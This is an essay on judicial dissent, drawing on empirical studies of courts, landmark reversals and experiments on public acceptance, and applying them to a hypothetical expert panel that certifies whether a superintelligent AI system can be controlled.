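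The caseload data are more convincing. Across the 12 regional appeals courts between 1990 and 2006, a 10% heavier caseload per judge was associated with a dissent rate about 7% lower (for example, 2.8% instead of 3.0%). Busy judges presumably disagree as often but dissent less, although some of the extra cases may have been easy ones.

The evidence on goodwill is less clear. Dissents were more common in appeals courts with more judges, which fits the idea that judges avoid dissenting when they will soon sit with the same colleagues again. The Fifth Circuit's dissent rate fell from 3.6% to 1.7% when it became two smaller courts in the early 1980s, but Epstein and colleagues found that a rising caseload explained the fall and the number of judges did not.

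### Votes that change before publication

Researchers can sometimes observe hidden disagreement by comparing a court's private first vote with its published ruling. In *Strategic Policy Considerations and Voting Fluidity on the Burger Court*, Maltzman and Wahlbeck (1996) did this for the US Supreme Court under Chief Justice Warren Burger, from 1969 to 1985. At least one justice changed sides in 36.6% of cases, although the average justice did so in only 7.5%.

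Most justices who switched votes joined the majority. Justice Byron White moved to the majority in 22.5% of the cases where he was in the minority at the first vote, but moved to the dissent in only 3.3% of the cases where he began in the majority. If draft dissents often persuaded justices, more of the switches should have been toward the dissent. The imbalance doesn't prove social pressure, because a good majority opinion can persuade people too. Maltzman and Wahlbeck attribute the switches mainly to justices acting strategically to get the policies they wanted, and only in limited instances to uncertainty about the case or to institutional pressure. Such bargaining might make the ruling better, or it might make it vaguer.

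An earlier court provides a clearer example of justices keeping their disagreement to themselves. In *Vote Fluidity on the Hughes Court*, Cushman (2016) examined the justices' docket-book records of their private votes in 62 major decisions from the 1934–1936 terms. The justices often changed position between the private vote and the ruling. The court was unanimous surprisingly often for such a turbulent period, which Cushman attributes to a norm, learned on earlier courts, that justices who lost the private vote joined the majority. James McReynolds and Pierce Butler, who had a reputation as the court's most stubborn conservatives, did so most often in these cases.

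Chief Justice Hughes defended dissent, but justices on his court who disagreed with a ruling often chose not to dissent even though they were free to, so some of the court's unanimous rulings did not reflect real agreement. The same may well be true of the court under Taft, which was mostly unanimous.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has rules that make it harder for a dissenter to withhold an argument from colleagues. A justice who plans a separate opinion must tell the others as soon as the state of the deliberations permits (Federal Constitutional Court, 2014). The opinion must set out a view the justice has already expressed in those deliberations. The justice normally has three weeks to submit it after the decision is final. Until the court announces the decision or prepares it for delivery, any justice can request further deliberation if a separate opinion gives cause for it,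 and a justice who wants to change their vote can demand it.

This deals with part of Luchaire's worry. A German justice can't save a new argument for publication, and a colleague who finds the written dissent convincing has a way to reopen the discussion. The court keeps its drafts and voting papers separate from the files outsiders can normally request, so it is hard to find out how often a reopened discussion has changed a ruling.

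### Workload and goodwill at the Czech Constitutional Court

The Czech Constitutional Court has allowed separate opinions since it was founded in 1993. Its 15 judges serve renewable ten-year terms and decide most cases in chambers of three. *Disagreement on a Bench* (Paulík and Vartazaryan, 2024) analysed 4,608 of the court's decisions, up to the end of 2022, to find out when judges write separately. It counted dissents and concurrences together because many older decisions don't distinguish them.

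In full rulings, judges wrote separate opinions in 4.3% of chamber decisions and 39.4% of decisions by the whole court, which generally hears the more political cases. The odds that a judge would write one were nearly twice as high on controversial subjects such as discrimination or the return of confiscated property. The odds also rose by about 3.6% for each of the court's earlier decisions that the ruling cited. Paulík and Vartazaryan treat the number of these citations as a sign of complexity.

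Judges with more unfinished cases wrote fewer separate opinions. Each unfinished case lowered a judge's odds of writing one by 0.34%. Judges had about 108 unfinished cases on average, but the number varied widely, and a judge with 54 more than usual would have had about 17% lower odds. The American results point the same way, though Paulík and Vartazaryan cite a study of the Supreme Court of Canada that found no link between workload and dissent.

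Paulík and Vartazaryan also tested whether judges keep quiet to stay on good terms with their colleagues. If so, judges should write separately more often as a change in their chamber's membership approaches, because they have less time left with the same colleagues. The estimated effect among the Czech judges was close to zero, and Paulík and Vartazaryan conclude that judges don't seem to take collegiality into account.

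Their estimate points slightly in the opposite direction and is statistically significant. Each additional month before the change went with about 0.9% higher odds of a separate opinion. If the unit is one month, as their summary figures suggest, the odds were roughly 50% higher four years before a change than just before it. That difference is hard to dismiss, and it doesn't support the idea that judges hold back while they have years left together. *Disagreement and dissent on a bench* (Paulík and Vartazaryan, 2024), an earlier draft, used time in office instead, found no effect, and took this as a sign that judges cared about collegiality to a constant degree. The evidence doesn't settle much, because it can support either reading.

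Nearly all the judges interviewed thought, to varying degrees, that judges in a civil-law court shouldn't display dissent. That suggests some of them suppress disagreements, but the study can't show how many. Czech judges vote in secret and can vote against a ruling without writing anything, so nobody outside the court can calculate how many disagreements lead to a dissent, the *d* in the American formula.

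### Whether the rulings were right

None of these studies measures whether courts that allow dissent reach the correct result more often. They count words, dissents and changed votes, partly because there is no list of correct legal answers to check rulings against.

Iaryczower, Shi and Shum (2016) came closest to testing this in *Can Words Get in the Way?*, a study of about 3,200 criminal cases in US appeals courts. They counted a ruling as a mistake if it overturned a correct trial decision or upheld an incorrect one. Since they couldn't observe mistakes directly, they modelled how judges with different leanings and imperfect information would talk and vote, and worked out which versions of the model fitted the actual votes. They then estimated how often the same judges would have been wrong if they had voted without talking first.

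Discussion reduced mistakes when the judges tended to disagree from the start or when each had poor information. When they were like-minded and well informed, discussion generally led to more mistakes. A judge who had correctly spotted an error by the trial court, for example, might drop the point after inferring that the others had seen something different. A certifying panel would probably have both divided members and poor information, so the result mildly supports deliberation. It doesn't show that panels should publish dissents, since all the judges in the study could dissent and Iaryczower and colleagues varied only whether the judges talked to each other.

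A theoretical model, however, gives some support to Luchaire's belief that judges do better work when they have to keep talking. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, analyses a committee that can keep gathering information until enough members agree. In the model, requiring broader agreement leads to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, and makes it harder for impatient members to force an early vote.

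Banning published dissents doesn't force a majority to win over more colleagues, since a narrow majority of France's Constitutional Council can still outvote the other members. A certifying panel could require seven votes out of nine and still publish any dissents. The majority would then have to persuade more members and also answer those it couldn't persuade.

Researchers could test the effect on accuracy more directly outside the courts. They could give small groups of engineers the evidence from old safety decisions whose outcomes are known, let only half the groups publish dissents, and compare how often each half approved a design that later failed.

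## Whether a visible split weakens a ruling

Even if the right to dissent makes rulings more accurate, it might also weaken them, because a published dissent shows that the judges disagreed. Learned Hand, a US appeals judge, wrote in 1958 that "disunity cancels the impact of monolithic solidarity", on which he thought judges' authority largely depends. He expected that people who learned that even the best-qualified judges couldn't agree would feel free to ignore the ruling if they didn't expect to be caught. Salamone (2014), in *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion*, collects similar warnings from Supreme Court justices, including Edward White in 1895 and Stephen Breyer in 2000, both of whom were dissenting at the time.

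Research on *procedural justice* suggests that dissents should make a ruling easier to accept, especially for the losers. Its main finding is that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the process was fair. To someone who has lost a case, a dissent is evidence that at least one judge listened.

### Brown v. Board of Education

The standard example of a court seeking unanimity is *Brown v. Board of Education*. In May 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. The decision rejected the use in schools of the "separate but equal" rule, which Justice John Marshall Harlan had dissented from in 1896. The justices were deeply divided when they first discussed the case. Earl Warren, who became chief justice while it was pending, feared that any dissent would feed public resistance. He put off a formal vote, spoke to his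 colleagues individually, and wrote a short opinion that avoided accusing the South. Stanley Reed, the last holdout, eventually joined it.

The court made compromises to reach unanimity in *Brown*. According to a commentary on the legal site FindLaw, unanimity was worth having, but Warren gave up some doctrinal clarity to get it. The court also postponed for a year the question of how quickly schools had to desegregate, and then set no deadline.

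Civil rights groups could now say that the law was clear, but many white southerners resisted anyway. In 1956 about a hundred southern members of Congress signed a manifesto against *Brown*. Ten years after the ruling, only about one in a hundred black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. A dissent from a southern justice might have made the resistance worse, but nobody can test that. Political scientists have therefore run experiments in which they tell randomly chosen people different things about the same ruling.

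### American experiments

An early study compared opinion polls from before and after 18 Supreme Court decisions and found that unanimity made no significant difference, but only two of the 18 were unanimous. In 2005 James Gibson and two colleagues ran an experiment about an imaginary ruling on the disputed Florida ballots from the 2000 presidential election. They told some respondents that nearly all the judges had agreed and others that the judges had split along party lines, and found little difference in acceptance of the ruling.

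James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott suspected that feelings about that election were too strong for any experiment to change. In 2009 they published their own experiment, in which political science undergraduates at the University of California, Davis, read invented reports of Supreme Court rulings on abortion, school prayer and bankruptcy. The researchers randomly varied which side won, whether the court was unanimous or narrowly divided, and whether it followed precedent. They then asked the students whether they agreed with the ruling and whether they accepted it as the final word.

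Unanimity increased support on all three issues, but later papers disagree about its effect on students who disliked the outcome. *Public Perceptions of Judicial Unanimity and Dissent* (Salamone, 2011) reports that unanimity helped only among students who already favoured the outcome, while *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions* (Bentsen, 2019) reports that it helped among opponents too. The two papers may be describing different measures, since a student could accept a ruling without agreeing with it.

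Salamone also points out that the students learned about the vote and the treatment of precedent together, so they may have been reacting to the combination. His own experiment varied only the vote and the outcome. He surveyed 600 Americans online about three invented Supreme Court rulings. These concerned same-sex unions, whether employers may read messages on company phones, and whether people must try mediation or arbitration before suing over a contract. He told respondents that the vote was 9–0, 8–1 or 5–4, or told them nothing about it. The table gives the percentage who accepted each ruling among people who had opposed its outcome beforehand.

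| Issue | No vote given | 9–0 | 8–1 | 5–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex unions | 28% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Messages on company phones | 32% | 41% | 45% | 46% |
| Contract disputes | 29% | 46% | 46% | 38% |

On contract disputes, both large majorities raised acceptance by about 17 percentage points, a statistically significant effect. A single dissent did no harm, which doesn't fit Warren's belief that the court needed every vote. On company phones, the 5–4 ruling had the highest acceptance, but its 14-point advantage over the version with no vote was not statistically significant. Salamone then reweighted the respondents to make the groups he was comparing more alike in their politics, age and strength of opinion. In the published article, he concludes that opponents of a moderately important ruling are more receptive when the court is divided.

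That conclusion needs some caution. On company phones, the 5–4 group was only 5 points above the unanimous group, with 57 and 69 people in the two groups. Before the reweighting, Salamone made 36 comparisons of agreement or acceptance between a group that knew the vote and one that didn't. Three were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

In another of his experiments, about a 2005 Supreme Court decision, the vote made essentially no difference to how many people disagreed. According to The New York Times, Cass Sunstein concluded from such results that it "remains an unproven hypothesis" that 5–4 rulings threaten the court's legitimacy.

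### A Norwegian experiment

Norway's Supreme Court resisted publishing its judges' opinions for more than four decades, partly because it worried about its reputation. It has published them since 1863, and about one decision in five now includes a dissent.

In late 2016 Bentsen surveyed 1,085 members of a nationally representative panel about three invented rulings by five judges. The most heated case concerned whether immigrant children could stay in Norway if the state deported their parents, who were living there illegally. The others concerned messages on work phones and whether quarrelling neighbours could go straight to court. Bentsen told some respondents that the court was unanimous, some that it had split three to two, and some nothing about the vote.

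People who learned of a three-to-two split in the asylum case were 9 percentage points more likely to find the ruling acceptable than people who learned nothing about the vote. This was the only statistically significant effect of the vote across the three issues. Bentsen attributes it to procedural justice, but the survey didn't measure whether respondents thought the judges had been fair. Unanimity also seemed to raise acceptance of the asylum ruling, by 5 points, so acceptance was only about 4 points higher with a split than with a unanimous vote. Perhaps any detail about the vote makes an imaginary ruling seem more carefully considered.

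The Norwegian question was also milder than the American one. Salamone asked people who disagreed with a ruling whether it should be final or there should be an effort to change it. Bentsen doubted that Norwegians would think of challenging their Supreme Court and asked only how acceptable the decision would be.

### Salience and prior opinion

Researchers partly attribute these mixed results to an issue's *salience*, or how much people care about it. Most people have no firm views on contract mediation, so they are willing to defer to nine judges who agree. Someone with a settled opinion about same-sex unions is unlikely to change it because of a vote count. On issues in between, people may care enough to resent losing but still be influenced by knowing that some judges took their side.

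Prior opinion matters because most people who already like the outcome accept the ruling anyway, so a more united court can't raise their acceptance much. In Salamone's experiment, between 85% and 97% of them accepted the ruling, whatever the vote.

This explanation fits the Norwegian results less well. The split had its clearest effect on the most contentious issue, and Bentsen found no significant difference between people who liked the outcome and people who didn't. He suggests that a polarised public may expect its judges to be polarised too. Alternatively, asylum may be less contentious in Norway than abortion is in the United States, which would make it a moderately salient issue. Either could be true, but a theory is hard to test if researchers can reclassify an issue once they know the result.

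People's acceptance of a ruling depends much less on the vote than on whether they like the outcome. Among Norwegians who learned nothing about the vote, those who disliked the outcome were 53 points less likely to accept the asylum ruling than those who liked it. The gaps on the other two issues were 61 and 68 points.

Robinson and Evans (2025), in *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, found something similar when they varied how a judge wrote. Participants watched a video of a police chase or of a protest outside an abortion clinic, then read an opinion that ruled for one side and was written in either an even-handed or a one-sided way. Agreeing with the ruling improved people's view of the judge's fairness four times as much as even-handed writing did in one experiment, and ten times as much in the other. Even-handed writing had no detectable effect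 on how legitimate people thought courts were. These findings make it less likely that losers take much comfort from seeing their arguments treated well, though a respectful majority opinion isn't the same as a dissent.

Recent work gives more reason to doubt that unanimity can win over a hostile public. *No Shelter in Unanimity: The Limits of Consensus for Supreme Court Legitimacy* (2026) uses three experiments based on real Supreme Court material. In *Supremely Polarizing*, Davis and Hitt (2026) find that Republicans and Democrats now see the court very differently, so the older American experiments may not predict how people would react today.

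### What the newspapers add

Most people learn about rulings from the news. Zilis (2017), in *The Political Consequences of Supreme Court Consensus*, examined how three American newspapers covered a random sample of prominent rulings from 1981 to 2007. After controlling for factors such as how controversial the issue was, he estimated that 79% of the coverage of a unanimous ruling would be favourable, compared with 58% for a 5–4 ruling.

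Quotations from the majority opinion made up about 8% of the coverage of unanimous rulings and 3% of the coverage of 5–4 rulings. Coverage of a prominent ruling averaged about 5,600 words, so someone who read all of it would see about 450 words of a unanimous opinion, but only about 170 words of the majority opinion in a 5–4 case.

Zilis also ran an experiment with two versions of a news story about a real free-speech ruling. The versions differed only in whether supporters had "praised" the decision or opponents had "criticized" it. Readers of the version with praise supported the ruling significantly more. Together, these results suggest that a split may lose a court more support through press coverage than the survey experiments can measure. But the cases that divide judges often have good arguments on both sides, which journalists might report even if nobody dissented.

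### Whether governments obey

Public approval of a ruling is different from legitimacy, which is the belief that a court has the right to rule. *Trust in the (Measures of Legitimacy of) Courts* (2026) describes legitimacy as goodwill that survives unpopular decisions. The experiments on votes mostly measured approval or acceptance of one ruling, while Dunoff and Pollack studied legitimacy and found that dissents had little systematic effect. Compliance is separate from both, because a government can respect a court and still ignore an expensive order, or despise a court and obey it to avoid trouble at home.

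*The Dilemma of Dissent* (Naurin and Stiansen 2020) examines compliance with two human rights courts that have little power to enforce their rulings. Naurin and Stiansen expected dissents to reduce compliance by making it harder for campaigners and sympathetic officials to say that the law is on their side. They counted only dissents that could help a government resist, leaving out those by judges who wanted the court to go further.

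The Inter-American Court of Human Rights tells a state exactly what it must do, such as pay a victim or change a law, and later holds hearings on whether the state has complied. Naurin and Stiansen analysed 1,272 of these orders, from 138 judgments against 21 states. States had fully complied with 55% of them. After adjusting for differences between the cases, Naurin and Stiansen estimated that the chance of full compliance was 24% for an order with a dissent and 56% for a unanimous one.

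The gap is large, but only 80 orders had a dissent, and they came from 11 judgments against six states. The gap also appeared only when Naurin and Stiansen compared similar kinds of order, because most of the dissents concerned payments, which states make more readily than they change laws or prosecute offenders.

One study measured how long states took to comply with 3,735 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. About 11% of the judgments had at least one dissent in the government's favour, and states took about five months longer to comply with these than with similar judgments without one. The delay was close to eight months when three of the seven judges dissented, and about 11 months when half of the judges from other countries did. States typically took 51 months to comply, so even the longest of these delays added only about a fifth.

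Politicians do use dissents in this way. In a House of Lords debate about whether Britain should comply with the *Hirst* ruling on prisoners' votes, Lord Scott, a former senior judge, said that many people found the dissents "far more convincing than those of the majority". Italy's Constitutional Court went further in 2015 and treated the existence of dissents as one sign that Italian courts need not follow a Strasbourg judgment.

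Still, the dissents may not have caused the delays, because governments would often have resisted the rulings that divide judges anyway. At the Inter-American Court, judges whom the accused state had appointed for the case wrote most of the dissents, and no judge dissented from an order when the state had admitted responsibility. Naurin and Stiansen controlled for these signs of resistance, but they calculate that a fairly weak unmeasured factor could account for the Inter-American result. They also tried to isolate the effect of dissent using the partly random selection of European judges, but the method wasn't powerful enough. They conclude that the evidence is suggestive and don't recommend suppressing dissents.

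### A split over safety

Naurin thinks any committee whose authority rests on expertise will find it harder to convince the public if its members disagree. For a certifying panel, it also matters which way the panel votes.

If the panel voted seven to two against certifying a system, the ban would continue to bind companies. A company that wanted to build the system could quote the two dissenters to legislators, much as Lord Scott quoted the dissents in *Hirst*, and a government worried about foreign competition might enforce the ban less strictly. The evidence from human rights courts is fairly relevant, although governments could enforce a domestic ban with penalties that those courts don't have.

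A vote to certify would lift the ban without requiring anyone to act. It would also be a public assurance that the system was safe enough to build, which people should believe only as far as the evidence warrants. If two of nine qualified experts think the system could escape human control, the public *should* be less confident than if all nine were satisfied.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much less. Suppose that, before the vote, a system is equally likely to be controllable or uncontrollable. Each of the nine members judges independently, with a 90% chance of voting to certify a controllable system and a 30% chance of doing so for an uncontrollable one. By Bayes' rule, each vote to certify multiplies the odds that the system is controllable by 0.9/0.3, or 3, and each vote against divides them by 0.7/0.1, or 7.

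| Vote to certify | Odds that the system is controllable | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 19,683 to 1 | 99.99% |
| 8–1 | 937 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 45 to 1 | 98% |
| 6–3 | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
| 5–4 | 0.1 to 1 | 9% |

Under these invented figures, a five-to-four vote to certify the system would give the public good reason to think it was *uncontrollable*, because experts this reliable would very rarely cast four votes against a controllable system. Real experts' votes wouldn't be independent, so even a unanimous vote would deserve much less confidence than the table suggests. But a bare majority could still be a poor basis for lifting a ban.

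If people reacted to a safety certification as Norwegians in the experiment did to the asylum ruling, a published warning from two panel members might make the public *more* comfortable with the AI system, because the process looked fair. A fair process is a sensible reason to accept an unwelcome immigration ruling, but it wouldn't make the AI system easier to control.

Warren had good reason to want Reed's vote, because he expected people to defy the ruling. If the chair of a certifying panel talked the last doubter into joining without answering the doubt, the public would see a 9–0 vote when the members were really split 8–1. In the example above, the system would be about 21 times as likely to be uncontrollable as the published vote implied.

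## How dissents became majority law, and how often

When Stanley Reed gave up his dissent in *Brown*, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a doctrine that John Marshall Harlan had opposed alone in 1896. Reversals like this are the best evidence for Hughes's hope that a dissent can persuade judges of a later generation. In the four cases here, later judges adopted one dissent almost word for word, praised another, and did not quote the other two, though lawyers often tell these stories as if the dissenter had won the argument.

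### Harlan on segregated trains

An 1890 Louisiana law required railways to carry black and white passengers in separate carriages. Homer Plessy, who had one black great-grandparent, sat in a white carriage in 1892 to test the law and was arrested. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), seven justices upheld the law. They held that separation didn't imply inferiority, and that black people who thought it did were choosing to see it that way.

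Harlan replied that everyone knew the purpose of the law was to keep black people out of white carriages. "Our constitution is color-blind," he wrote, and a state couldn't sort citizens by race on a public railway. He predicted that the ruling would prove as harmful as *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to black Americans. In the same opinion, he wrote that the white race was dominant in the United States and that he expected it to remain so.

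By 1954 the court's membership had changed entirely, and civil rights lawyers had spent two decades winning narrower cases, including one in 1950 against a separate law school in Texas. The lawyers admired Harlan's dissent, and a colleague remembered their leader, Thurgood Marshall, reading it aloud when he was discouraged.

Chief Justice Warren didn't cite Harlan's *Plessy* dissent in *Brown*. He relied on segregation's psychological harm to children, whereas Harlan had argued that citizens are equal before the law. Warren did cite another Harlan opinion, an 1899 ruling that let a Georgia county close its black high school while keeping a white one open. Harlan's conclusion in *Plessy* prevailed without his reasons, and people still disagree about what those reasons imply. When the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in 2023, justices on both sides argued over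 what he had meant by "color-blind".

### Brandeis on wiretapping

Taft, who thought dissents egotistical, wrote the majority opinion in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), which drew four dissents. Roy Olmstead ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle during Prohibition, and federal agents tapped his phone lines for months without a warrant. Five justices held that this wasn't a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects", because the agents hadn't entered his home or office or taken any object.

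Brandeis answered that the amendment's framers had known only crude ways of getting at private papers. The government now had subtler methods, and he expected it to find more, including ways to reproduce a document in court without taking it from its owner's drawer. He thought the amendment protected a "right to be let alone", however the government intruded.

None of those justices was still on the court when it decided *Katz v. United States* in 1967. FBI agents had fixed a microphone to the outside of a public phone booth that Charles Katz used for illegal betting. Electronic eavesdropping had become common, and under the old rule a case could depend on whether a microphone had penetrated a wall. The court held, with one dissent, that the agents had carried out a search and needed a warrant.

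In *Katz*, Justice Potter Stewart wrote for the majority that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places", which is close to Brandeis's view. But Stewart didn't quote Brandeis's dissent. He cited an 1890 article on privacy that Brandeis had co-written, while explaining that the states, not the Fourth Amendment, were mostly responsible for protecting a general right to be let alone. Later courts took their test, whether someone had a reasonable expectation of privacy, from a concurrence in the same case by John Marshall Harlan, the grandson and namesake of the *Plessy* dissenter.

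In 2018, Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion limiting police access to mobile phone location records quoted Brandeis's warning about subtler ways of invading privacy. Brandeis's dissent fits Grimm's observation about German dissents that depend on assumptions about the future, since Brandeis had predicted the technology fairly well.

### Stevens on private life

In 1982 an Atlanta police officer arrested Michael Hardwick in his bedroom under Georgia's law against sodomy. The Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four in *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986). Harry Blackmun wrote the main dissent. In a shorter dissent, John Paul Stevens argued that a majority's traditional belief that a practice is immoral isn't a sufficient reason to ban it, and that the Constitution's protection of liberty covers the intimate choices of unmarried people as well as married ones.

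*Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) concerned a law similar to the one in *Bowers*. Justice Anthony Kennedy quoted both of Stevens's points and wrote that his analysis "should have been controlling in *Bowers* and should control here". Empirical SCOTUS's *The Recent Role of Separate Opinions*, an analysis of how justices cite one another, uses Stevens's opinion as an example of a dissent that anticipated the law.

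By then, only two of the five justices in the *Bowers* majority were still on the court, and the number of states with such laws had fallen from 25 to 13. Lewis Powell, who had cast the deciding vote in *Bowers*, told law students in 1990, after he retired, that he had probably made a mistake. Stevens was still on the court and joined the new majority.

### Lord Atkin on detention

In his dissent in the wartime case *Liversidge v Anderson*, Lord Atkin relied on the ordinary meaning of English words. He pointed out that a rule that applies if a man has a broken ankle doesn't apply if he merely *thinks* he has one. In the same way, "reasonable cause" had to actually exist, and the minister's belief that it did was not enough. Atkin insisted that this was as true in war as in peace.

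British judges gradually abandoned the majority's reading in *Liversidge*. Within ten years Lord Radcliffe, giving the Privy Council's opinion in another case, warned against treating it as a general rule. In 1963 Lord Reid called *Liversidge* a "very peculiar decision". In *Rossminster*, in December 1979, Lord Diplock said the majority had been "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong" and that Atkin had been right.

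The admission was easy to make by then, because the war had been over for 34 years. *Rossminster* was about tax officers who had raided homes and offices and taken documents. The House of Lords endorsed Atkin's limit on official power but ruled for the officers, so Diplock didn't need the endorsement to reach his result.

### From three years to fifty-eight

The table adds five other reversals and puts the shortest delays first. It counts from one decision to the next. (Lawyers usually date *Liversidge* and *Rossminster* by their printed reports, 1942 and 1980.)

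| Dissent | Later ruling | Years | The new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone in *Gobitis* (1940) | *Barnette* (1943) | 3 | Schools can't force pupils to salute the flag |
| White in *Booth* (1987) | *Payne* (1991) | 4 | Juries considering a death sentence may hear about the victim's life and the family's loss |
| Denning in *Candler* (1951) | *Hedley Byrne* (1963) | 12 | People can sometimes sue over careless advice even without a contract |
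| Stevens in *Bowers* (1986) | *Lawrence* (2003) | 17 | States can't punish private, consensual gay sex |
| Black in *Betts* (1942) | *Gideon* (1963) | 21 | States must provide lawyers for poor people accused of serious crimes |
| Atkin in *Liversidge* (1941) | *Rossminster* (1979) | 38 | Courts can check whether an official really had reasonable cause |
| Brandeis in *Olmstead* (1928) | *Katz* (1967) | 39 | Eavesdropping can be a search without a physical intrusion |
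| White and Rehnquist in *Roe* (1973) | *Dobbs* (2022) | 49 | States may ban abortion |
| Harlan in *Plessy* (1896) | *Brown* (1954) | 58 | States can't segregate public schools by race |

Four of the nine dissents took 38 years or more to become majority law. These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so their average delay is weak evidence of an ordinary dissent's prospects.

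Conservatives as well as liberals have won through old dissents. In *Dobbs*, Justice Samuel Alito quoted Byron White's charge in dissent that the *Roe* majority had exercised "raw judicial power". White's dissent in *Booth* also became law, but much sooner.

*Candler* differs from the American cases because Denning dissented in the Court of Appeal, and a higher court, the House of Lords, corrected the majority. No higher body can do this for a dissenter on a final court or on a certifying panel whose rulings can't be appealed.

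A dissent that becomes law can also be overruled later. SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight* describes how Sandra Day O'Connor, in a 1983 dissent, proposed judging abortion laws by whether they placed an "undue burden" on the woman. The court applied that test nine years later in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, in a main opinion that O'Connor wrote with two other justices. In 2022 *Dobbs* overruled both *Casey* and *Roe*.

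### New judges, changed minds and new facts

*Dobbs* is the clearest case of a court reversing itself because its members changed. Five justices voted to overrule *Roe*. Donald Trump had appointed three of them since 2017, after promising during his campaign to choose judges who opposed the decision. The arguments against *Roe* had been available since 1973, but five justices had never before voted to overrule it.

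Judges sometimes change their own minds, as three justices did after *Gobitis*. In 1940 eight justices let a Pennsylvania school district expel two Jehovah's Witness children who wouldn't salute the flag, and Harlan Fiske Stone dissented alone. Mobs attacked Witnesses in many places after the ruling. Two years later, Hugo Black, William Douglas and Frank Murphy said in another case that they now thought they had been wrong. With Stone, they made only four votes. Two new justices completed the six-to-three majority that overruled *Gobitis* in *Barnette*, so neither the changed votes nor the new appointments would have been enough alone.

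New facts mattered most in *Katz* and *Gideon*. Under the *Betts* rule, a poor defendant in state court was entitled to a lawyer only in special circumstances, such as illiteracy, which judges had to assess case by case. By 1963, 22 states were asking the Supreme Court to abandon the rule. Black wrote the unanimous opinion in *Gideon*, 21 years after dissenting in *Betts*.

Safety dissents, too, are probably most likely to succeed through new facts, since experts can test a dissenter's prediction against what the AI system does. But the facts that vindicated Black came from a series of unfair trials, and the legal system could still be improved after each one. If a dissenter warned that people would lose control of a superintelligent system, the confirming evidence might arrive too late for anyone to act on it.

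### Signals to litigants

If a dissent can guide later litigants, as Baird and Jacobi suggest, the dissenter may win a majority without waiting for new colleagues. Their main example is a park in Macon, Georgia, that Senator Augustus Bacon left in his will for white people only. The city eventually let black people in. When the park's board sued, the city handed control to private trustees so that they could keep the park segregated. In *Evans v. Newton* (1966), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the park still had to admit everyone.

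Black dissented, arguing that the case was about Georgia's power over wills and trusts and that no city had to hold property it didn't want. Bacon's heirs then sued to get the land back, and the Georgia courts agreed that segregation was an inseparable part of the will. In *Evans v. Abney* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld that decision in an opinion by Black. The land went to the heirs, and the park closed to people of all races.

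Three of the six justices in the 1966 majority had left by January 1970, and only seven justices took part in the later decision. The three original dissenters and the new chief justice, Warren Burger, would have won four to three even without Justice White, who had voted with the 1966 majority but switched sides. Baird and Jacobi emphasise that White switched in response to the argument about state power, and they mistakenly write that only one member of that majority had left. Black may well have given the heirs the idea, but the change of judges was enough to explain their victory.

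The statistical part of the study covers the 1953 to 1985 terms. Baird and Jacobi divided the court's cases into 11 areas of law and looked for dissents that raised federalism (the division of power between the states and the national government) when the majority opinion didn't mention it. They found 166 such dissents (98 conservative and 68 liberal), or about 1% of cases. They then examined whether the court decided more cases in the same area on federalism grounds over the next six years, and whether those rulings moved towards the dissenters' side.

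To measure the movement, they used scores that place each justice on a liberal–conservative scale based on past votes. They treated the average score of the justices in each majority as the ruling's position. Their model also allowed for changes in the court's median justice, so that shifts caused by new appointments wouldn't be counted as successful dissents.

Every five federalism dissents were followed by one extra majority opinion on federalism in the sixth year (0.20 per dissent). Conservative dissents moved the later federalism rulings 0.14 points to the right, and liberal dissents moved them 0.22 points to the left. When Baird and Jacobi looked only at dissents from five-to-four and six-to-three rulings, the shifts were 0.29 points for conservative dissents and 0.25 for liberal ones.

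Baird and Jacobi call the main effect "extremely large", which seems overstated, because the shifts were about 19% and 30% of the standard deviation of the court's movement (0.74). The extra federalism opinions also appeared clearly only in the sixth year. The estimates for the first five years were small, two of them were negative, and the sixth-year result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold on the stricter, two-sided test. Baird and Jacobi had expected a delay about that long, because a new case takes years to reach the court, so they didn't simply pick the best year afterwards.

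A deeper problem is that dissenters read lawyers' briefs. If lawyers were already making more federalism arguments in some area, a justice might repeat one in a dissent shortly before more such cases arrived. The dissent would then be an early sign of the trend, and the figures could be the same even if no lawyer had read it.

### A dissent addressed to Congress

Legislators can change the law without waiting for a court to admit a mistake. Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a Goodyear tyre plant in Alabama, discovered after many years that the company had been paying her less than men in the same job. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), five justices held that the 180 days she had to complain began with each discriminatory decision about her pay, so her complaint came far too late.

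Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, argued that employees often can't know what their colleagues earn, and that every smaller pay cheque renewed the discrimination. She said it was now up to Congress to act. Empirical SCOTUS quotes several members of the House of Representatives who cited her dissent in a debate that year.

The first bill passed the House but failed in the Senate. After the 2008 elections brought in more Democrats, Congress passed the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act, and the new president, Barack Obama, signed it in January 2009. The Act restarts the 180 days with each unequal pay cheque. The change took 20 months, faster than any reversal in the table, though Ledbetter never received the money a jury had awarded her.

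*Supreme Court dissents' role in shaping our laws*, an article by the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian legal group, compares dissents to a roadmap for Congress and later judges. The comparison works for *Ledbetter* because the court had interpreted a statute, which Congress could rewrite, rather than the constitution. If a legislature had made a certification the condition for lifting a ban on superintelligence, it could restore the ban by statute, so a dissenting expert would have reason to write for legislators too.

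### How often later courts cite a dissent

Most dissents never become majority law. Epstein and colleagues sampled Supreme Court opinions from three terms and counted how often later judges cited each one, over about 20 years for the most recent term and longer for the others. They separately examined the 206 cases with only one dissenting opinion, which more than one justice might have joined.

| Cases with one dissenting opinion | Majority opinion | Dissent |
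|---|---|---|
| Average citations by the Supreme Court | 7.81 | 0.24 |
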